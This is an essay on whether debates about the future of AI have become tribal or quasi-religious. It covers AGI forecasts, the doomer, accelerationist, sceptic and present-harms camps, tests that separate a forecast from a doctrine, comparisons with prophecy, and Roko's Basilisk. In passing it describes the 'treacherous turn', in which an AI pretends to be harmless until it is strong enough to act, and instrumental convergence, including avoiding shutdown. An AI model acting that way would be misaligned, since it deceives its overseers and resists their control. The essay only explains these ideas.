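# Tribalism and quasi-religious fervour in debates about the future of AI

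## What is being predicted, who predicts it, and when a forecast counts as a doctrine

People who build, study and write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what it will become, often in religious language. Critics have called the movement for faster AI development a cult, and have said the same of people who fear an AI catastrophe. The insult implies that some claims about the future of AI have stopped working as forecasts and become doctrines, which their holders protect from evidence and treat as a condition of belonging. Evidence can bear on this charge, but high confidence alone does not make a claim a doctrine. Other tests are needed, and applying them requires some background on what is being predicted and by whom.

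### The claims in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary in important ways. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. People disagree about whether either will arrive, when, and whether the result will be catastrophic or wonderful. A person's forecast of the arrival date is called a "timeline", and ideally it spreads probability over many years. "P(doom)" is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

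Much of the argument is about a feedback loop in which AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems, so that each generation could speed up the next. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion" if the speed-up is very large. The idea is older than the AI industry. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, traces it to I. J. Good and to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected the event between 2005 and 2030. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" that many people in AI safety now share. They expect the loop to start within a few years, to produce systems far more capable than the ablest humans soon afterwards, and to transform the world very shortly after that, whereas electricity took decades. Each step combines a view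 about direction with a view about speed and scale, as Williams notes, so one can accept the direction but doubt the speed.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, makes bolder forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. They also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

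Ege Erdil, who works at the same company as Hassabis, has a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave this figure in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel (2026) published on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's 2040 date need not contradict Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, since a system could reach human-level cognition well before AI had automated all work.

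Larger groups give later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI most exactly, as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Combining the expert figures gives about a 40% chance of agreed AGI by 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's advances, so these forecasts may already be out of date.

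Forecasts differ just as widely on whether the outcome will be good. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that figure along with estimates of 20% from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a 50% chance of disaster if development presses ahead at full speed. Yet 57.5% of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 42% of the public. A person can think that AI will probably be good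 and still see a serious chance of ruin.

### Four camps, and the people who fit none of them

The **risk-concerned**, whom opponents call "doomers", think advanced AI may well cause catastrophe. They argue that companies do not know how to make a system more capable than its makers reliably want what they want, and that a race between companies leaves no time to find out. Much of the early concern grew in two overlapping networks, the rationalist community, devoted to better reasoning, and the effective altruist community, devoted to doing the most good. It has since spread well beyond them, and hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of their forecasts carry a condition that people tend to drop when repeating them. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will likely kill everyone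 within a few years, Kokotajlo objected. The actual claim was that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless the companies slow down substantially.

**Accelerationists** want AI developed faster and with few restraints. The movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, dates from a 2022 newsletter by pseudonymous authors; its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Supporters hold that technological progress is how humanity escapes poverty, war and climate change, so every delay also harms people. They generally regard the risk of extinction from AI as negligible. If it weren't, they think many AI systems competing in open markets would contain it better than a central regulator could.

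**Sceptics** doubt that AI can, or soon will, transform society as the other camps expect, though they do not necessarily think it trivial. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They reject the habit, common to utopians and dystopians, of treating AI as something like a separate species. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They are largely sceptical about how fast institutions absorb a technology. Other sceptics doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, also a Turing Award winner, argues that language models lack a model of the physical world and cannot reach human-level intelligence by growing larger.

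**Present-harms critics** argue that talk of distant AI futures distracts from the harm AI does now, and many of them are also sceptics. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, records their case. They say that an elite, theatrical focus on extinction crowds out concrete harms that affect more people, and that fear of doom can be used to steer regulation. Some speakers call any probability of doom invalid, arguing that the scenarios rest on unknown mechanisms or ascribe intentions to systems that cannot have them.

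The camps are useful labels for positions but much less useful for classifying people, many of whom don't fit neatly into one. Amodei runs a leading laboratory, thinks there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, and has published a second essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier", as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197*. Erdil expects full automation within a working lifetime but thinks it is too early to pause. Smith doubts that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. Williams, a self-described sceptic, thinks the people Williams affectionately calls crazy are right about the direction.

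### What AI can do in late 2026

Some older arguments, such as the claim that AI systems are fancy auto-complete, no longer fit the facts. Williams gives the main evidence. The length of software task that leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration.

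However, white-collar work has not vanished. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their use in real jobs. Automation of physical work is further behind. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Why these futures are hard to know

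Nobody has watched a civilisation build AGI, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate how often it goes well or how long it takes. They instead draw comparisons with electrification, where productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades, or with the growth of computing power, and their forecasts depend heavily on which comparison they choose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, returns to this problem throughout. Language models largely drafted the review, and the authors checked it. It points out that AI researchers know the field but have no training in forecasting, that superforecasters have the reverse problem, and that nobody has grounds for giving one group's forecasts more weight than the other's.

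Feedback is slow as well. Someone who predicts AGI for 2040 gets no score until 2040, and a good record on next year's questions may not carry over. Interim measures help less than one would hope. Researchers released a test of expert knowledge called MMLU in 2020, when the best-known model scored about 43%; by 2023 a successor had reached 86%, and the test could barely tell leading models apart. Daily experience divides people too. One reader told Patel that he used AI at work day in and day out and saw nothing like what Patel described. (The record of past forecasts is mixed in an instructive way: Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most groups were too slow over the last 18 months and AI company leaders slightly too fast.)

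Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two events sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues separate three things a forecaster might have in mind: the first system with a given ability, its wide deployment, and a measurable change in society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

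Loose terms also let people claim that AGI has arrived without giving others a way to check. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test. Even when there is a test, the result can depend on how it is run. The model in question, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests.

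Better definitions would not end the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The evidence is thin enough for reasonable people to disagree about it, so persistent disagreement is not, by itself, a sign of tribalism.

### Four signs of a doctrine

A forecast has begun to turn into a doctrine when some or all of the following hold:

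1. No observation would count against it, and no date could pass that would embarrass it.
2. Its holders do not revise it when relevant evidence arrives.
3. Membership of a group predicts who believes it better than the evidence does.
4. People who dissent from it lose standing in the group.

A full doctrine needs both protection from evidence (signs 1 and 2) and belonging (signs 3 and 4). A stubborn loner may show signs 1 and 2 but have no group, and a fashionable opinion that everyone drops when the facts change shows only sign 3.

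One sign that a forecast has become a doctrine is that nothing would count against it. Forecasts of catastrophe are at risk of this because nobody would be left to score the final event, and a year without catastrophe proves little. The claim that AI will never "really" understand anything is also at risk if the person who makes it will not name a test. But every camp could say in advance what observations would count against its view. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether larger models cope with truly novel problems, how deeply firms build AI into their work, and what share of AI research AI performs. The *AI 2027* scenario included checkable numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress on those measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

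A forecast may have become a doctrine if its holders don't revise it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and gave reasons. In November Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast again, after METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration reached a level that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Both revisions moved towards the conclusion the group is famous for, and a change in the unwelcome direction is a harder test. A lack of revision is also ambiguous. Over nine months, 74% of participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel stayed within one point of their earlier rating of AI's importance, on a scale that runs to ten. Some may have ignored the news, while others may have expected it and had no reason to change their rating.

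**Group over evidence.** Forecasts that follow a group rather than the evidence are the easiest sign to see and also to misread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave AI catastrophe a median probability of about 50% before the event. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The gap may reflect who chose to attend rather than the group's influence, since worried people choose events about AI risk. The two surveys also differed slightly in question wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress separated them. Showing a group effect would require comparing people who have seen the same evidence but belong to different groups, or tracking people's forecasts as they join and leave groups.

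**Dissenters lose standing.** The penalty has to fall on the person, through lost invitations, funding or friends. Sharp criticism alone doesn't count, since healthy groups also argue against bad claims. Public admissions of error are weak evidence that the penalty for dissent is low. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, now admits to having underestimated the pace. People who expect fast progress are likely to welcome that admission, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an admission of having overestimated the pace.

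Confidence and urgency are often mistaken for signs of a doctrine. A forecaster who gives more than even odds to an intelligence explosion before 2029 has made a bold claim, but one that can be checked within a few years, unlike many cautious statements. An urgent forecast can still admit doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, warned that AI able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year, and immediately added, "We also might not." Lifland and colleagues rushed out their November forecast because they thought the matter was pressing, but they also asked readers to correct their mistakes.

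Moral seriousness doesn't show that a forecast is a doctrine either. A 10% chance of catastrophe is low but grave, like a 10% chance of a bridge collapsing, and a person who thinks disaster unlikely can reasonably devote a career to preventing it. An accelerationist can just as reasonably grieve over cures that come late, and a present-harms critic can be angry about an injustice that has already happened. A calm manner doesn't rule out doctrine, since a sceptic who has dismissed every advance since 2020 and cannot say what would change their mind shows signs 1 and 2 as clearly as any prophet.

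## Comparing AI forecasts with religious prophecy

Scholars of religion were comparing AI forecasts with prophecy long before chatbots became popular. Many current forecasts descend from the work of writers who described the future in almost religious terms, and they often share a structure with older stories about the end of the world. Some critics conclude that the forecasts deserve little belief. These critics are largely right about the history and partly right about the resemblance, but both are weaker reasons for doubting the forecasts than they appear.

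### From Good's machine to Kurzweil's law

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion. An "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would also be better than people at designing its successors. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This is a short deduction that makes no appeal to history or destiny, and one can dispute a specific step, for instance by denying that each improvement makes the next one easier.

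Other writers reached similar conclusions by extrapolating trends. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal output into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. Adams later applied the law to thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In an account published in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann said that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

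In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that the singularity was inevitable. He thought people could be surer of the event than of the technical process behind it, which he considered unpredictable and "not important". His 1993 paper for NASA named three mechanisms: steady acceleration, an intelligence explosion, and competition, since nobody would hold back from so large a prize. Fisher and Severini think the belief in competition is partly self-fulfilling, because rivals who are convinced that AGI is coming will race to build it. Investors now fund that race.

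Fisher and Severini call Vinge's position "strong transformationalism", the view that a radical transformation is certain. Weak transformationalists think it is only probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weak view in 2009, arguing that the transformation depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

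The inventor Ray Kurzweil has given the strong view its fullest defence. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off. But he argues that technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially, because a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, and each curve is steeper than the last. He calls this the "Law of Accelerating Returns" and traces it from the Big Bang through chemistry, life, brains and tools to a fusion of human and machine intelligence, which he expects in the mid-2040s. After that, he expects intelligence to spread out and saturate the universe. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and he has called the Singularity our "destiny".

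Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole cascade is the middle of one larger S-curve. The data so far can hardly settle this, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost exponential. On the standard S-curve, a quantity x with a ceiling K grows at the rate r·x·(1 − x/K), and the bracket is close to 1 while x is far below K. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about when growth will level off. Forecasting with an S-curve is no safer. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72% of people. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Modis had offered the figure as notional, but Fisher and Severini point out that a "natural" S-curve for all of history needs as much defending as a natural exponential.

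Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which did more than any other book to bring AI risk to elite attention, set Kurzweil's law aside and relied on surveys of experts, who expected human-level AI by about mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the law still influenced the respondents' answers. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran, and the response rate was 31%. People who attend AGI conferences have probably read Vinge and Kurzweil. The worry is reasonable, but Fisher and Severini don't show that the respondents got their dates from either writer.

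### The shape of the story

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular science books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the remaking of people in purified bodies so that they can live there. In the AI books, the new world is virtual, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines. Apocalyptic writers relied on God to guarantee the outcome, whereas the AI authors rely on evolution.

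*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compares AI forecasts with millenarianism, the belief that an imminent upheaval will replace the present order with a transformed one. Thelot divides the typical millenarian story into six stages and finds an AI counterpart for each.

| Stage | Religious version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled present | A fallen world, far from paradise | Frail bodies and limited minds |
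| Prophecy | A warning that calls its hearers to prepare | AI will free people from their bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster, which sift out the worthy | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Threat to survival | A last battle between good and evil | A superintelligence that does not share human values |
| Intervention | A divine saviour | Researchers who solve the alignment problem in time |
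| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom | Abundance, life on other planets, digital immortality |

Stories of this kind also have an elect, the few who foresee the end and will survive it. Thelot says the people saved by uploading their minds or leaving the planet would be those who could pay. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises another elect, the technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it.

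The match is real, but Thelot assembles it from the views of people who disagree with one another. The soiled body and the digital paradise come mainly from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, while the threat to survival comes from people worried about AI risk. People who campaign against extinction think it avoidable and expect no paradise after it, whereas Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. The campaigners' warnings are closer to the Book of Jonah, in which Nineveh repents and survives, than to the Book of Revelation.

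Thelot's focus on story also weakens the essay's treatment of the arguments. It conflates the "treacherous turn", in which a system pretends to be harmless until it is strong enough to act, with "instrumental convergence", the thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Either could be true without the other, and neither has an obvious counterpart in scripture.

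Some people in the industry use religious language themselves. Elon Musk has compared unchecked AI to a "digital God", according to The Irish Times (2025), and the investor Peter Thiel gave four sold-out talks in San Francisco on the Antichrist.

### Roko's Basilisk and a church for AI

The best-known case of a religious argument appearing among atheists dates from 2010, when a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on the rationalist forum LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence is devoted to human welfare. People die every day that its creation is delayed, so it has reason to want people in the past to have hurried. It cannot act on the past, but if people today can predict that it will punish everyone who knew it was possible and did not help, the prediction may lead them to help now. The punishment could fall on simulated copies of people long dead. Anyone who has never heard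 the argument is safe, since a threat cannot influence a person who doesn't know about it. The thought experiment is therefore known as "Roko's Basilisk", after the mythical creature that destroys anyone who meets its stare.

The argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who did not help create it closely resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of infinite reward or punishment makes it prudent to believe in God. It has similar weaknesses. There is no reason to expect this superintelligence rather than one that would punish the people who *did* help. Punishment also could not change what people had already done, so the machine would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, except under an unusual theory of rational choice in which it should act as people had predicted.

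Singler (2017), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the episode as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in a setting that its members consider secular. The forum's members contrasted their rationality with religion and spoke somewhat scornfully of "Goddists", but they had themselves arrived at the idea of eternal punishment for unbelievers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, removed the post and banned the subject for five years because, he said, it had done some readers "actual psychological damage".

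It is unclear how many people believed in the Basilisk. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, ranks it as the largest or most influential belief community built on fear of an AI deity, but gives no membership figure, and it is hard to see what would count as membership. The encyclopedia entry *Roko's basilisk* notes that later writers dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated. Yudkowsky wrote in his notice that the harm justified the ban even if everything in the post was false, and that he hoped it was. Some LessWrong members pointed out at the time that the argument drew on Pascal's wager.

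Literal worship of AI is rare. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. According to Epstein, it told the US tax authorities that it would pursue the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski asked what else one should call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he said it would not be a god who makes lightning. The church closed in 2021 and gave its funds of roughly $170,000 to a civil rights charity. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests the church was not very active. Levandowski reopened it in 2023 and spoke of "a couple thousand people". Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing.

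### Cult, conspiracy theory and schism

Some writers use the comparison polemically, to accuse people as well as to point out a resemblance. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, groups seven movements under an acronym of their initials: transhumanism, extropianism (an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks to the settlement of space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). Gebru and Torres hold that these movements share ancestors in twentieth-century eugenics and amount to a secular religion offering both utopia and apocalypse. In their account, accelerationists and doomers are two wings of one faith, and both use enormous imagined futures to excuse harm in the present.

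The seven TESCREAL ideologies do overlap in people and ideas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, have both called themselves transhumanists. But Gebru and Torres apply the label to anyone who appears to endorse even one of the seven, which would include a donor who discovered effective altruism through malaria nets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said of the charge, "I've never in my life met a cosmist". The transhumanist writers Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory.

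Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres but is blunter. Maréchal describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", calls the belief in it "bonkers", and argues that the belief now matters because "the kooks are now in power" and are dismantling the institutions that protect everyone else. Some believers do talk about AGI this way, but many forecasters have something more modest in mind. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, treats AGI as a commercial product that outperforms most professionals at a stated price, and someone could expect that by 2050 without believing it would be omniscient. The political charge that a few very rich people are using a story about the future to escape democratic control could be correct whether or not AGI is near.

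The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, calls a machine that can do everything better than people "a dream, unmoored from reality". The ethicist Shannon Vallor told Heaven that AGI, unlike earlier next big things such as computers and the internet, doesn't exist. But computers didn't exist either when people first designed them. Conspiracy theories also normally allege a secret plot, whereas the AI companies have announced their aim publicly.

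A better objection to AI forecasts is that the goal keeps moving. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) observes that human-level AI always seems to lie in the future, which makes AI look like a millenarian project. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) treats the excitement with suspicion, partly because definitions of AGI are "all over the map". This counts against vague forecasts of AGI, but much less against a forecast that specifies what the system will do and by when.

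Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published in *The Economist* in 2023, treats both the risk-concerned and the accelerationists as sects. It starts with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian of two centuries ago who proposed a religion of progress under a 21-member "Council of Newton", and whose followers split into feuding groups. In Farrell's account of the present schism, one sect worships progress, the other lives in terror of godlike machines, and both got their ideas from Vinge. The investor Marc Andreessen called the people worried about AI risk a "cult", then published a manifesto that uses the words "we believe" 113 times and lists patron saints. The first saint listed is the online persona of e/acc's founder, who describes that movement as a "meta-religion". Farrell mainly complains that the quarrel crowds out practical questions about who controls AI and who benefits.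 He also claims that it makes those caught up in it "more likely to say and perhaps believe stupid things", a psychological claim that counting the creeds in a manifesto cannot test.

### Whether the likeness counts against the forecasts

Thelot concludes from the parallels that AI warnings are of less concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This inference needs defending, because a claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the theory partly because of its resemblance to Genesis. Later evidence supported Lemaître.

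Some objections concern the forecasts themselves and can be assessed without comparing them to religious prophecy. The science writer Adam Becker, whose book Lawfare reviewed, argues that visions of limitless energy and an immortal future in space ignore physical limits. Fisher and Severini ask whether innovations will arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. They cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. Effort could double far faster if AI can do the research, but if it can't, the intelligence explosion stalls.

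The likeness might still be indirect evidence against AI forecasts, because similar predictions have a poor track record. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, all of them wrong. But *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the list would contain only failures however reliable such predictions were. This does not apply to predictions of paradise, because people would be alive to record a correct one. Most of the dates also rest on religious authority, and grouping AI forecasts with them assumes that the similarity in story matters more than the difference in the reasons behind the predictions.

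Climate science is a useful check on the comparison because it too can be told as a story of a world spoiled by greed, prophets whom the powerful ignore, fire and flood, and a last chance to repent. The student essay holds that climate science nevertheless escapes the comparison because its predictions came true: all 17 climate models in a review of work from 1970 to 2000 correctly projected warming, and ten of them got the rate about right. That seems correct, but then the verdict depends only on whether the predictions came true, so the resemblance to religion is irrelevant. The essay judges AI unfavourably by the same test, citing disappointments from 1973 and 1992. More recent AI forecasts have mostly erred by expecting too little, so the test now favours sceptics less. Some of the risk-concerned also claim the standing of climate science without having its record. Futrelle (2026), in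 *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, calls people who doubt a forecast "deniers", the same name used for people who reject decades of measurements.

Nuclear strategy is closer to the AI case, because it also concerns a catastrophe that has never happened. ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, which presents Geraci's later work, notes that the conflict with the Soviet Union produced anxieties that surfaced in both American science and religion. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Snow was wrong about the certainty, but the danger was real, and the treaties that governments went on to sign were not a waste of effort. A forecast can therefore overstate the likelihood of a real danger. The main difference from AI is that by 1960 everyone knew the bomb worked, whereas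 nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

The template fits sceptics as well. Maréchal's essay has a corrupt present, a small group of scholars who saw the danger early while the elites ignored it, an approaching catastrophe for democracy, and a call to resist before it is too late. Ball is as sure of the future as any forecaster of doom. The title of *We're all going to die, but not from AI* rules out an AI catastrophe, and Ball attributes the idea of one to the AI industry. The philosopher John Searle held that only biology can produce genuine intelligence, which leaves the human mind with something like the special place that the soul once gave it. These resemblances do not refute Maréchal, Ball or Searle, because the template fits nearly every urgent warning, and some reassurances, whether they are true or false.

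The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that a claim about disaster can deserve attention even if it is probably false. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of extinction "fearmongering", and critics quoted in the *Washington Post* who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Price argues that the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that studying it costs C and would avert a fraction f of the expected loss. Studying it is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(f × L), a threshold that falls as L grows. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price takes this rate as a rough upper bound on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

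Given that bound, the likeness to prophecy would justify ignoring the risk only if it were extremely strong evidence against it. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave extinction or something similar a 5% chance. If the resemblance to religion divided the odds by ten, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, which is still about fifty thousand times Price's limit.

Price considers the objection that this reasoning would let anyone demand anything by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Roko's Basilisk works this way. Price answers that the probabilities given by leading AI scientists are far from tiny, and that one has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. The argument is sound, but it supports only studying the risk and taking proportionate precautions. It gives no reason to think catastrophe is likely, or to accept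 any particular date or policy.

It also depends on the experts, and here the history of the idea does matter to some extent. If researchers give high numbers because they all read the same books and went to the same conferences, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, even if they are right. Fisher and Severini doubt Bostrom's surveys for this kind of reason. They also place a heavy burden of proof on anyone who says that AGI is near, while Price places it on anyone who would dismiss the danger. These positions are compatible because Fisher and Severini are asking what would justify confidence in a forecast, and Price is asking what would justify ignoring one.

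Reading texts can show where an idea came from and whether a forecast names an event and a date, so that it can be proved wrong. Adams's date, 2025, passed without the straight line to infinity he forecast. Vinge's window closes in 2030, and Kurzweil's forecast runs to the mid-2040s. Texts show much less about how many people believe a forecast, how they treat colleagues who stop believing it, or what they will do if the date passes without the event. Learning that requires observing the believers, as a team of psychologists did in the 1950s when they joined a small group that was waiting for a flood.

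## How promises about AI attract money and commitment

A forecast can survive without devoted believers if enough people have a stake in it. Once engineers have taken jobs on the strength of a promised technology, investors have bought shares in it and governments have planned around it, they all stand to lose by admitting a mistake, so they may keep supporting a forecast they privately doubt. From outside this can look like a doctrine, because nobody revises the forecast when the evidence changes. Sociologists have studied this process since the early 1990s, mostly in technologies unrelated to AI.

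### How a promise becomes an obligation

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) examined a research project at the chemicals company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Researchers begin by saying, usually in vague terms, that a technology could do something valuable. A funder who believes them provides money and some protection from competing demands. In exchange, the researchers have to specify what they will deliver and then deliver it. If they deliver some of it, they can make a larger promise and start again. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, call this a promise–requirement cycle. They note that repeated rounds can, but don't always, narrow the gap between the promise and the actual work.

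*The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) gives a clear example from French farming after the Second World War, when farm leaders, plant breeders and civil servants promised that hybrid corn would modernise a backward sector. The government planned to raise corn yields by a third between 1948 and 1952. That required American seed, which the Marshall Plan paid for, then a national seed production system, and then public research to breed varieties suited to French conditions. By then, abandoning hybrid corn would also have meant abandoning several institutions.

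Promises also give participants a shared script, so each knows roughly what the others will do. Joly and Le Renard credit van Lente with this point, which helps explain why people find it hard to leave. A seed producer who has planned around what farmers and ministries will do next year can't easily change course alone.

The field's best-known statement is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). It argues, according to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) adds that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet demonstrate its practical value. AGI is an extreme case of this.

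People do abandon promises, though. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) finds that early hopes for biotechnology are rarely in proportion to the eventual results. *Competing expectations* (Bakker, 2011) finds that the hydrogen car fell out of favour largely because its supporters had promised too much. Bakker also finds that when expectations are low, the people who choose which technologies to back will back fewer, partly because backing many signals that none of them is convincing.

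### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In the founding press release, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They also admitted that the outcome was uncertain. Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that the backers had committed $1 billion. The venture expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). On an early mission page, OpenAI said it would not keep information private for private benefit.

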